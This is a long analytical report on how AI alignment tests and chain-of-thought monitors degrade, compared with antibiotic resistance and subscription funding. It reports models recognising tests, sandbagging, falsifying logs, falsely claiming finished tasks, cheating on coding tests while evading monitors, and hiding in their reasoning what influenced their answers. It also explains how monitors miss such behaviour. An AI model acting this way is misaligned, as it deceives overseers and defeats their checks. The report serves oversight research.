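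Each point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The best classifier fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0. If reuse had caused the fall, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, since they came from the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause and that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the classifiers recovered almost all the lost accuracy.

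This is reassuring for a developer who uses a test to rank models, but less so for one who releases any model that misbehaves in under 1 per cent of scenarios. That release rule depends on the absolute score, and a small difference in how the researchers picked images changed most ImageNet scores by more than ten points.

Repeated use also makes smaller tests unreliable sooner. The organisers of ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that entrants can work out features of hidden tasks from how their scores change when they change their programs. Nobody has measured how much overfitting resulted. For the next version, the organisers made two sets of 120 tasks, one for scores during the contest and one for the final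 result. Kaggle, which hosts many such contests, also holds back a private set until the end, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that private scores reflect a model's ability more accurately than public ones.

The theory behind Thresholdout assumes that held-out items are independent samples from the situations that matter. Scenario tests often break this assumption, since 1,000 scenarios written from 20 templates may give little more information than 20 scenarios would. The assumption fails more seriously when a model can recognise a test. Unlike an image classifier, a language model might behave well whenever it suspects a test, so its score can measure its behaviour in tests precisely but still be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Using more items or releasing fewer scores does not fix this problem.

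### Damage without a decision

Training can damage a held-back tool even if nobody uses the tool to choose or correct anything. Training that scores only a model's answers can also change its chain of thought, an effect called spillover. The same weights produce both, so training that removes admissions of doubt from answers may remove them from the reasoning too. The model also writes its answer after its reasoning, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, training will reinforce both.

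Redwood Research says that researchers have observed spillover and thinks it could plausibly harm monitorability more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading did. Redwood gives no figure for the size of the effect.

Human raters can have a similar influence. Korbak and colleagues note that seeing the chain of thought may affect which answers raters prefer. A reward model trained on those preferences will then favour some kinds of reasoning, even if it never reads any. A developer can prevent this by hiding the reasoning from raters. Rewards for brevity can also make reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a short chain of thought can be enough for the task and still leave out what a monitor needs. The paper also investigates whether training can restore lost monitorability by increasing the information that the reasoning and the answer share,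 without using any monitor's verdict.

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes train new models to imitate earlier models' outputs, so a new model could inherit reasoning that monitors cannot use. A reader of Redwood's review suggested that imitation might do harm even if the earlier model's reasoning was informative, by teaching the new model that its reasoning should look nice. The reader was unsure how much this matters.

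Redwood estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accidental grading taught OpenAI's models to leave misaligned goals, or other worrying things, out of their reasoning. If it did, training on those models' transcripts could pass the habit on to models that never had a faulty grader. A developer who returns to an earlier copy of a model after such an accident should therefore also remove the affected copy's transcripts from any training data.

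Test material can enter training data too. Testing a model on a company's servers gives the company the test items, and published papers often describe scenarios in detail. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such contamination in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In ARC puzzles, numbers stand for colours. The researchers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. They concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC data, but they could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

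Chollet and colleagues also warn that a private set gives less protection if it closely resembles public material. An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Searching the training data for canary strings would not reveal this problem.

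### Training that teaches models to recognise tests

Training scenarios that resemble tests may also make a model better at recognising tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of evaluation scenarios grew during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When researchers suppressed the features behind this recognition, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says his understanding is that this model's awareness came mostly from the alignment stage of its training. That would be consistent with the training scenarios having looked like tests, but it wouldn't prove that they did.

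OpenAI's results show that a model can learn to recognise alignment tests without training on similar scenarios, so keeping those scenarios out of training may not prevent it. Part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's model o3 was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment scenarios. During that training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

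OpenAI also measured a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. Metagaming rose even in scenarios where the amount of reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning did not explain the increase. The next table compares o3 late in its capability training with the released model, which had also gone through alignment training.

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
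|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported here |
| Underperforming on questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing about oversight, although the falsified logs look like a success for alignment training.

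### A budget for scores

A test is useless if its results never change what a developer does, so the practical aim is to limit how much each result gives away. Dwork and colleagues provide a simple way to count. If everything a team has learned from a test fits into k bits, the chance that the next score misleads them rises by at most a factor of 2ᵏ. Combined with a standard bound on sampling error, this means that a test needs about

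(k ln 2 + ln(2 ÷ β)) ÷ 2τ²

independent items to keep the next score within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β.

Suppose a developer has tested ten models and wants 95 per cent confidence that the eleventh model's score is within 10 percentage points of the truth.

| What the training teams learned about each earlier model | Bits in total | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | About 185 |
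| Pass or fail | 10 | About 530 |
| Score in whole percentages | 67 | About 2,500 |
| Which items it failed | Ten per item | No number is enough |

On these terms, a test with 1,000 independent scenarios allows about 23 bits, enough for 23 pass-or-fail results or three scores in whole percentages. With a margin of five points instead of ten, the same test allows only one pass-or-fail result. Results contain less information when failures are rare. For example, 100 results with at most three failures can form only 166,751 patterns, so they contain about 17 bits instead of 100.

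The bound is pessimistic about reuse, and ImageNet suggests that a large test may last much longer. But it is no protection against evaluation awareness, spillover or contamination, so a developer who stays within the budget still needs to check for them. A workable set of rules might look like this:

- **Who sees scores.** A small team that does not train models holds the items and reads the transcripts. Training teams learn only whether a model passed, and all of them draw on one shared budget.
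- **How often.** The test team runs the held-back test on release candidates and not on every saved copy, with a limit of perhaps three candidates per recipe. It also keeps a final set that nobody uses until the release decision.
- **How much detail.** The test team sets the pass mark before testing and reports no scores by item or by type of scenario.
- **What goes on record.** The test team logs every result, including those of versions that the company never releases.

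Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Even three attempts are a lot for a test that misses 10 per cent of misaligned models, because a training recipe that produces only misaligned models would get at least one of the three past the test 27 per cent of the time.

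A serious failure justifies breaking the limit on detail. If a model tries to sabotage its operators in a test, the engineers need to read the transcript and find out why. The test team should then move that scenario, and any others from the same template, to the expendable tests and write replacements that the engineers have not seen. When the budget is used up, developers can keep using the test for everyday development, but they need a new one for the release decision.

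## Checking that a held-back tool still works

A held-back tool can stop working even if nobody trains on it, so developers have to test it from time to time. Hospitals routinely check whether antibiotics still work, including ones their doctors rarely prescribe.

### How doctors track resistance

A laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample and exposes them to a drug at several concentrations. The lowest concentration that visibly stops growth shows how resistant the strain is. If that concentration is above an agreed limit, called a breakpoint, the laboratory reports the strain as resistant, because a safe dose would probably not cure the infection.

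National programmes collect these results. Denmark's, for example, recorded the fall in vancomycin resistance in chickens after the avoparcin ban. Since 2015, WHO has combined national figures in its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System. According to WHO's 2025 report, about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of drug and bacterium that WHO tracks.

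Nearly half of all countries sent no resistance data in 2023, and about half of the 104 that did lacked the systems to produce reliable figures. Sparse testing can also bias the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 infections are resistant, but doctors send samples only when the first treatment fails. If it fails for 90 of the resistant infections and 60 of the others, the laboratory will find resistance in 90 of 150 samples, or 60 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all the infections are resistant.

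AI developers have no equivalent of growing bacteria in a lab to see whether an antibiotic still works on them. The tools they would normally use to look for misalignment are the ones that need checking. Researchers therefore test the tools on cases where they already know the answer, because they arranged for something to influence the model or planted a fault in it.

### Measuring monitorability

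OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour, so the result depends on the monitor as well as the model. Monitoring can fail because the model's reasoning leaves out relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand the reasoning. The reasoning does not have to include every step, however. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this can still follow the working.

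OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments. Some ask which route the model took to a solution, using problems that have only a few possible routes. Others ask whether the model's output has a property that researchers can check separately, such as code that cheats on its tests. The remaining evaluations change something in the model's environment and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model. An intervention test of this kind works as follows:

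1. Researchers take a question and add something that might change the answer, such as a hint that points to a wrong option.
2. The model answers 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it.
3. The researchers compare how often the hinted answer appears. Say it appears 9 times without the hint and 21 times with it, an effect of 40 percentage points.
4. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced each answer.
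5. The researchers score the monitor's judgements. About 9 of the 21 hinted answers would probably have appeared anyway, so the score allows for the hint having caused only about 12 of them.

The score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of real cases and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

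Random variation can distort this score. If a hint has no effect, the hinted answer will still appear slightly more often with the hint than without it about half the time. The researchers would then penalize the monitor for missing an influence that did not exist. Guan and colleagues now split each set of 30 answers at random, using 18 to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and the other 12 to calculate the score, so a chance result in the first group cannot inflate the second. With answer rates like those in the example, the effect in the first group has to exceed about 30 percentage points to count as clear. The test therefore measures whether monitors notice strong influences and excludes most weak ones.

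This correction explained an apparent loss of monitorability during one of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, when the score on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to fall. The model had almost stopped responding to the intervention, and many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. From about step 600, fewer than 10 per cent of the questions showed a clear effect, and under the new method OpenAI reports no score when the share is that low. A falling score can thus mean that the model misbehaves less, so a developer has to count the real cases separately.

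The result also depends on what counts as detection. Some earlier tests checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it used one. It also covers later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful on other measures. A good monitor might catch some of those cases from the steps alone.

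### Planting faults in a model

Laboratories check their tests on reference strains whose susceptibility they already know. The closest equivalent in AI is a model with a planted fault. A developer copies the current model, trains the copy to misbehave in a particular way, and gives it to testers along with unaltered copies. The testers use the held-back tool without knowing which copy has the fault.

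OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra shows why such cases are necessary. The monitor's most serious category is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor has applied that category only by mistake or to synthetic cases made to test it. Without the synthetic cases, OpenAI would have no evidence that the monitor could recognise such a plan.

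Repeating the exercise on each new model can reveal that the tool has become less effective, but it takes many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about 200 known cases before the fall and 200 after it. Two hundred transcripts from one faulty model provide less information than 200 separate cases, because they all come from the same fault.

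A tool that catches planted faults may still miss natural ones. Researchers tend to plant faults they can describe, and the training that creates a fault may also make it unusually easy to find. That training could even make the tool work better on the faulty copy, hiding the decline the developer wants to measure, for instance if the copy learns from examples in which plans are stated openly. The general deception probes that failed in *The Obfuscation Atlas* might have looked reliable to a developer who had checked them only on deception written by researchers.

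The developer should also test whether the held-back material improves detection. In a simulated security exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a monitor based on the newer model GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of them when it read only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the result or say how many records the comparison covered. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions the monitor would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

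### Did accidental grading damage OpenAI's models?

After graders read the reasoning of several of its models by mistake, OpenAI had to check whether monitors could still use that reasoning. It could not rely on a monitor's output alone, because a monitor would not detect anything the models had learned to leave out.

OpenAI first compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI then found that the affected models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant through the stages of training where the grading took place. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

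OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any released model. The training was not enough to change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

Buck Shlegeris, who reviewed this evidence for Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. He judged that it removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence made a large effect unlikely, because one would have shown up in the rewards or the monitorability scores.

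He is still concerned about a rare but important loss. His hypothetical grader that penalises only mentions of power-seeking would act on 0.1 per cent of the exposed attempts, or 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts overall for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The comparison of graders would be too coarse to detect so few. The model could learn to stop mentioning its goals while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

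Whether so little pressure could teach a model anything depends on the scale of the training. If the whole run uses ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the penalised attempts would still contain about 150 million. Shlegeris argues that the affected training, even as a tiny fraction of the total, may exceed what researchers used in nearly all the published work on how quickly monitorability declines. His fraction of 1.5 in 10,000 is ten times too high for the power-seeking case, but it fits another case he considers, in which seeing the reasoning changes the grader's score in 1 per cent of graded attempts. The argument from scale is therefore weaker for the power-seeking case than the review suggests, though 150 million tokens is still a lot of training on one habit.

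Shlegeris thinks the power-seeking case is unlikely. OpenAI's staff agree, but told him they could not share their reasons. He also expects that such a model's reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do damage. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, which they might need when deciding whether to deploy it or train a successor on its transcripts.

OpenAI's case is more convincing the more the reader trusts the company. Shlegeris found it very reasonable if the missing details would support it, and somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone. He thought it was not at all convincing for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing what to report. He asked for one figure that would help, which is the average change in reward from seeing the reasoning, divided by the ordinary spread of rewards during training.

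He also wanted OpenAI to repeat its grading experiments on the kind of property that worried him. To do this, researchers could plant a fault by training a model to mention a power-seeking goal in one attempt in 1,000. They could then expose its reasoning to a grader that penalises such remarks, and count the remarks before and after. A sample of 3,000 attempts would be enough to notice if the habit disappeared, since a model that still had it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of producing no such remarks. Detecting a fall by half would take about 47,000 attempts before and the same number after, which is a small experiment for a company that trains models on trillions of tokens.

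### Decline without direct grading

Monitorability can also fall when nobody grades the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example so far. OpenAI measured its controllability, or how well it follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Long reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

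Low controllability had looked like good news only six months earlier. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study in which most leading models scored below 10 per cent on controllability. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. With Astra, however, controllability increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning.

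Controllability is an ability, and a model that can rewrite its reasoning when asked may never do so unasked. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. The intervention tests and the rest of the monitorability suite give more direct evidence, and Astra also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on those at most lengths of reasoning.

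Most of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, often only a little and sometimes almost none, which left the monitor with little to read. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments. It remained in two, including one that tests whether a patient's stated opinion sways the model's answers to health questions. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but the reasoning presented them as if the model had reached them independently.

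Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often included what had influenced them. But in one environment the score rose only because Astra hid a violation less well, so a higher score does not always mean a more transparent model.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies what affects controllability and a second warning sign, how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. Models could do more without written reasoning when initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor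 through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A year earlier, OpenAI had been more optimistic. It had examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material damage to monitorability, though it warned that much larger runs might cause some. From its own tests of unreleased models, AISI has since reached a conclusion similar to OpenAI's newer one. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

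A reserve cannot prevent this kind of decline because it controls only what goes into the training signal. A ban on grading the chain of thought removes one cause of decline, but as a model becomes able to do more of a task in its activations, it needs the text less as working memory, even if no one has ever graded that text. AISI's tests suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

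A developer can also slow the loss in other ways. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing this requires a monitorability tax. Asking a model follow-up questions about its answer also helped, especially when it had written little the first time. The useful information was mostly in the reasoning the model wrote before replying, and less in the reply itself, so this method also depends on the model writing down its reasoning.

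OpenAI has said it will not accept a further fall in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. For any such limit to work, a developer has to measure every tool again on each new model, because results from the previous model may no longer apply.

### Restoring a worn tool

A developer who finds that a tool no longer works can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but this discards the later training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests an alternative, an extra stage of training that makes the model's reasoning more informative about its output. The extra stage uses no monitor verdicts or labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model gets no direct feedback on what a particular monitor misses.

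For each task, the model makes n attempts. The reward for attempt i is

r(i) = [log P(output i | reasoning i) − log(average of P(output i | reasoning k) over all n attempts)] ÷ length of output i.

Suppose there are four attempts. The first output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 given the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely given the reasoning from any of the four attempts, the reward would be zero. Increasing this reward raises the mutual information between reasoning and output.

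The method concentrates on the least informative 75 per cent of attempts, so that a model cannot do well just by improving reasoning that is already clear. It also penalises the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. Without that penalty, the model could develop a private code in which ordinary words stand for different actions.

The researchers first tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model they had trained to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Training for brevity had lowered the score on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The extra training recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. It recovered 42 per cent of the loss on a broader set of questions and 24 per cent on competition mathematics, so the paper's claim to restore "most or all" of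 the lost monitorability is too strong for those two.

A harder case was a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests while getting past a monitor. Hidden tests showed which solutions really worked. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that really work | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms on other attempts | Missed cheating per 100 attempts |
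|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before restoration | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% | 85 |
| Restored, without the penalty | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% | 5 |
| Restored, with the penalty | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% | 17 |

With the penalty, missed cheating fell from 85 attempts in 100 to about 17. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less. If it had cheated this little but stayed as hard to monitor as before, the monitor would still have missed cheating in about 26 attempts. The version without the penalty cheated even less, but more than two thirds of its attempts neither cheated nor worked, and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

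The researchers distinguish two ways monitorability can improve. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning exposes what it is doing. In replacement, the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. Either may be welcome, but only revelation shows that a monitor can again detect misbehaviour it had missed. Even after restoration, the monitor missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

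A model could also earn the reward by writing better-looking text. Reasoning that ends by stating the answer predicts the answer very well, whatever led the model to choose it. Astra's reasoning on the health questions had this weakness, since it matched the answer but left out the patient's influence. A high rating for completeness and readability does not rule out the problem, because an invented justification can be both.

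An intervention test can show whether the reasoning is really informative again, provided that the hints are of kinds the restoration did not use. If it is, monitors should detect the hint's influence more often among answers that the hint changed. Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the output changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the text probably didn't determine the output. They can check for a private code by paraphrasing the reasoning, since a paraphrase should preserve ordinary meaning.

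As a further check, researchers could plant faults in several models, restore the models, and give their reasoning to a monitor that had no part in the training. They should report both how often each model still misbehaves and what share of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. Otherwise, a restoration that replaced a model's behaviour could be mistaken for one that revealed it.

Another risk is that restoration teaches a model to write openly in general but leaves it able to conceal particular things. *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee against this. After adjusting for length, the researchers found no meaningful increase in the restored GPT-OSS model's controllability on the science questions. That is mildly reassuring, but Astra's controllability was nearly four times its predecessor's, though no one had set out to increase it.

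## Paying for held-back tools and enforcing the rules

Planting faults, repeating checks and writing replacement tests all cost money. A tool that developers agree not to train on is also harder to sell than one they can use freely. Antibiotic companies have a similar problem selling drugs that doctors try not to use.

### Achaogen's bankruptcy

Achaogen, a California company, spent 15 years developing antibiotics against resistant bacteria. Its first product, plazomicin, kills a group of carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria in the test tube. According to Bloomberg Law's *Antibiotics Aren’t Profitable Enough for Big Pharma to Make More* (2019), these bacteria can kill up to half the people they infect. The US Food and Drug Administration approved plazomicin in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections.

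Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin earned $800,000 from its launch in July 2018 to the end of that year, according to BioCentury's *Achaogen files for bankruptcy amid continued headwinds for antibiotic developers*. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) puts the company's net loss for 2018 at $186 million. At that rate of sales, the drug would have needed more than a century to bring in enough to match that loss. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, and CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019) reports that campaigners for new antibiotics took this as more evidence that the market was broken.

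Stewardship was only part of the cause. The approval covered a small group of patients, and Achaogen had trouble raising money to market the drug. But a company that earns money only from sales has to sell more to recover its costs, which is what stewardship is meant to prevent.

Many large companies have left the field. Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026* (2026) describes an assessment of 25 drug companies that found the large research-based ones had cut their antimicrobial pipelines by 35 per cent. The assessment also identified seven innovative projects in late development, several of them at small companies with finances more like Achaogen's.

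### Paying for a drug to be available

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) pays for some antibiotics by subscription. The company receives a fixed annual fee however much of the drug doctors prescribe. An expert panel scores each drug, and the score determines the fee. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* gives these bands for England:

| Share of the maximum score | Annual fee |
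|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |

Contracts last three years at first, and the NHS can extend them to a maximum of 15. In return, the company must guarantee supply, tell the NHS how it plans to promote the drug, and stop tying its sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales. The NHS can move a drug to another band or end the contract if the drug becomes less valuable.

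The fees are meant to be England's fair share of what a company should earn worldwide. Pharmaceutical Technology puts that share at 2 to 3 per cent of the global market, and reports criticism that the lower bands are too small. If every country paid in proportion, the top band would bring a company between £670 million and £1 billion a year, and the bottom band between £170 million and £250 million. Even the bottom band would then have covered Achaogen's loss in 2018, but a company in that band with only the English contract would get £5 million.

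The scheme began with two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, which won contracts in July 2022. The Pharmacist reports that about 1,700 patients a year would be eligible for them. The maximum fee was then £10 million a year per drug, so the pilot cost at most about £12,000 per eligible patient. That is expensive as a price per treatment, but the fee also keeps the drugs available for when more patients need them. National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reports that the NHS planned to double the maximum fee.

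The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* gives the larger scheme's budget as £100 million a year, enough for five drugs in the top band or 20 in the bottom one. NHS England's tender, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England*, gives April 2026 as the planned start date for contracts. NICE, which assesses medicines for the NHS, runs the scoring. A notice about its work, copied in Stotles' *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme*, lists final evaluations for this tender and a "lessons learned" document among the remaining tasks.

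The results so far come mainly from the pilot, which showed that a health service and drug companies can agree on a price for keeping a drug available. Both drugs already existed, so the pilot can't show whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new ones.

The United States has debated a similar scheme since September 2020, when Senators Michael Bennet and Todd Young introduced the PASTEUR Act. Contagion's *The PASTEUR Act* (2026) reports that members of Congress introduced it for the fourth time in February 2026. LegiScan's *Comments* (2026) still listed the House version in committee in June. Young (2026) announced the Senate version on 24 June.

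The bill would put $6 billion into subscription-style contracts, according to a summary from Senator Michael Bennet (2026). It would also pay for stewardship programmes in rural hospitals and nursing homes (Contagion, 2026). These programmes matter because a fixed fee removes the company's reason to oversell a drug but doesn't stop doctors from overprescribing it.

The European Union has gone further, with a reform of medicines law that includes two incentives for new antibiotics. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted the reform in September 2026, and the European Parliament approved it on 25 November, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026).

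One is a voucher that gives a medicine an extra year of protection from competitors. Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026) explains that the developer of a priority antibiotic can transfer the voucher to another company, but that it can't be used on medicines with sales above a set limit. This rewards the developer without encouraging sales of the antibiotic, but other patients' medicines stay expensive for longer. Suppose a medicine costs health systems €500 million a year, and cheaper copies would cut that bill by 60 per cent. The voucher then costs them €300 million. If the medicine's owner buys it for €200 million, a third of that extra spending does not reach the antibiotic's developer.

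The other incentive is a voluntary subscription for member states. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), a press release from a network that campaigns for such funding, urges Germany to take part. A country that stays out still benefits if its neighbours' payments keep the drug in production, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

### Who would pay for alignment tests

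A company that writes tasks for AI developers can sell those tasks as training material, and developers need more of them for each new model. If the company writes a test for deception instead, developers would probably pay more to train on the scenarios than to receive a score. But selling the right to train on them would make the test less useful as an independent check.

A funder could follow the NHS's approach and pay the test maker a fixed annual fee to keep a stock of unused scenarios, run them on each new model and replace any that leak. The contract would forbid the test maker from selling similar scenarios for training, much as the NHS stops companies from rewarding sales staff for how much they sell. A panel could set the fee according to how much known misbehaviour the test catches that cheaper tests miss.

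Paying per use would do less harm with held-back tests than with antibiotics, because running a test doesn't by itself make it less effective. But the fee should not rise with the amount of detail the developer receives.

The cost of replacement depends on how widely developers share results. By the cautious bound in the section on indirect use, a test with 1,000 independent scenarios and a ten-point margin can give about 23 pass-or-fail results. A developer that tests three candidates for each of four releases a year would use 12 results a year, so the test would last nearly two years. If six developers did this and pooled everything they learned, it would last less than four months.

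Developers could pay for the tests used on their own models, but they may then gain access to those tests. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until OpenAI announced a high score in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from the company. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

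Independent organisers have difficulties too. The operators of Chatbot Arena, for example, allowed some companies many private attempts. A test maker that depends on developers for fees, publicity or access to models will find it hard to refuse requests for private attempts.

Foundations and governments have less reason to want a good score. In November 2026 the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $60 million over four years to CARB-X (2026), which funds early work on products against resistant bacteria. A grant like this can pay for inventing a test, but a subscription is better suited to the yearly cost of keeping the test secret and writing new scenarios. If governments pay, each will be tempted, like EU member states, to leave the cost to others, since every country benefits from a good test whoever pays for it.

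### Antibiotic effectiveness as a shared resource

Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for the others. Fish stocks are the usual example. Antibiotic effectiveness fits fairly well, because each course slightly lowers the chance that the drug will work for someone else.

Suppose a course of antibiotics gives a hospital's patient 1 unit of benefit and causes 5 units of harm by encouraging resistance. If 20 hospitals share that harm equally, the hospital bears only 0.25 units, so it will prescribe the drug even though the total harm is five times the benefit. If it holds back, it gets only a twentieth of the gain, and patients will keep arriving with resistant bacteria from elsewhere. Resistance also crosses borders. Researchers identified a transferable gene for colistin resistance in China in 2015 and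 soon found it in many other countries. In 2017, China stopped farmers from using colistin to promote animal growth.

By contrast, a developer who damages an alignment tool usually damages it only for itself, so the developer already has a reason to hold back.

There are several exceptions:

- Other developers may build on a model whose weights are public, and their versions can inherit reasoning that monitors can't use.
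- Developers may train on transcripts from another company's model, whether they bought them or collected them from the internet.
- Several developers may rely on one outside test, so a leak through any of them spoils it for all.
- A company may use another company's model as a monitor, and a fault in that model then affects both.

How often habits pass between companies' models in these ways, and how much this affects monitoring, is unknown.

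Competition gives a stronger reason for common rules. Suppose a developer gains 10 units by training on a held-back tool, 2 from a better product and 8 from customers it takes from its only rival. It also loses 4 units because it can no longer check its model as well. Training on the tool raises the expected harm from the model by 20 units, of which each of the two developers bears 1 and the rest of the world bears 18. The table shows the developer's total under these invented numbers.

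| | Rival holds back | Rival trains on its tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −9 |
| Developer trains on its tool | +5 | −4 |

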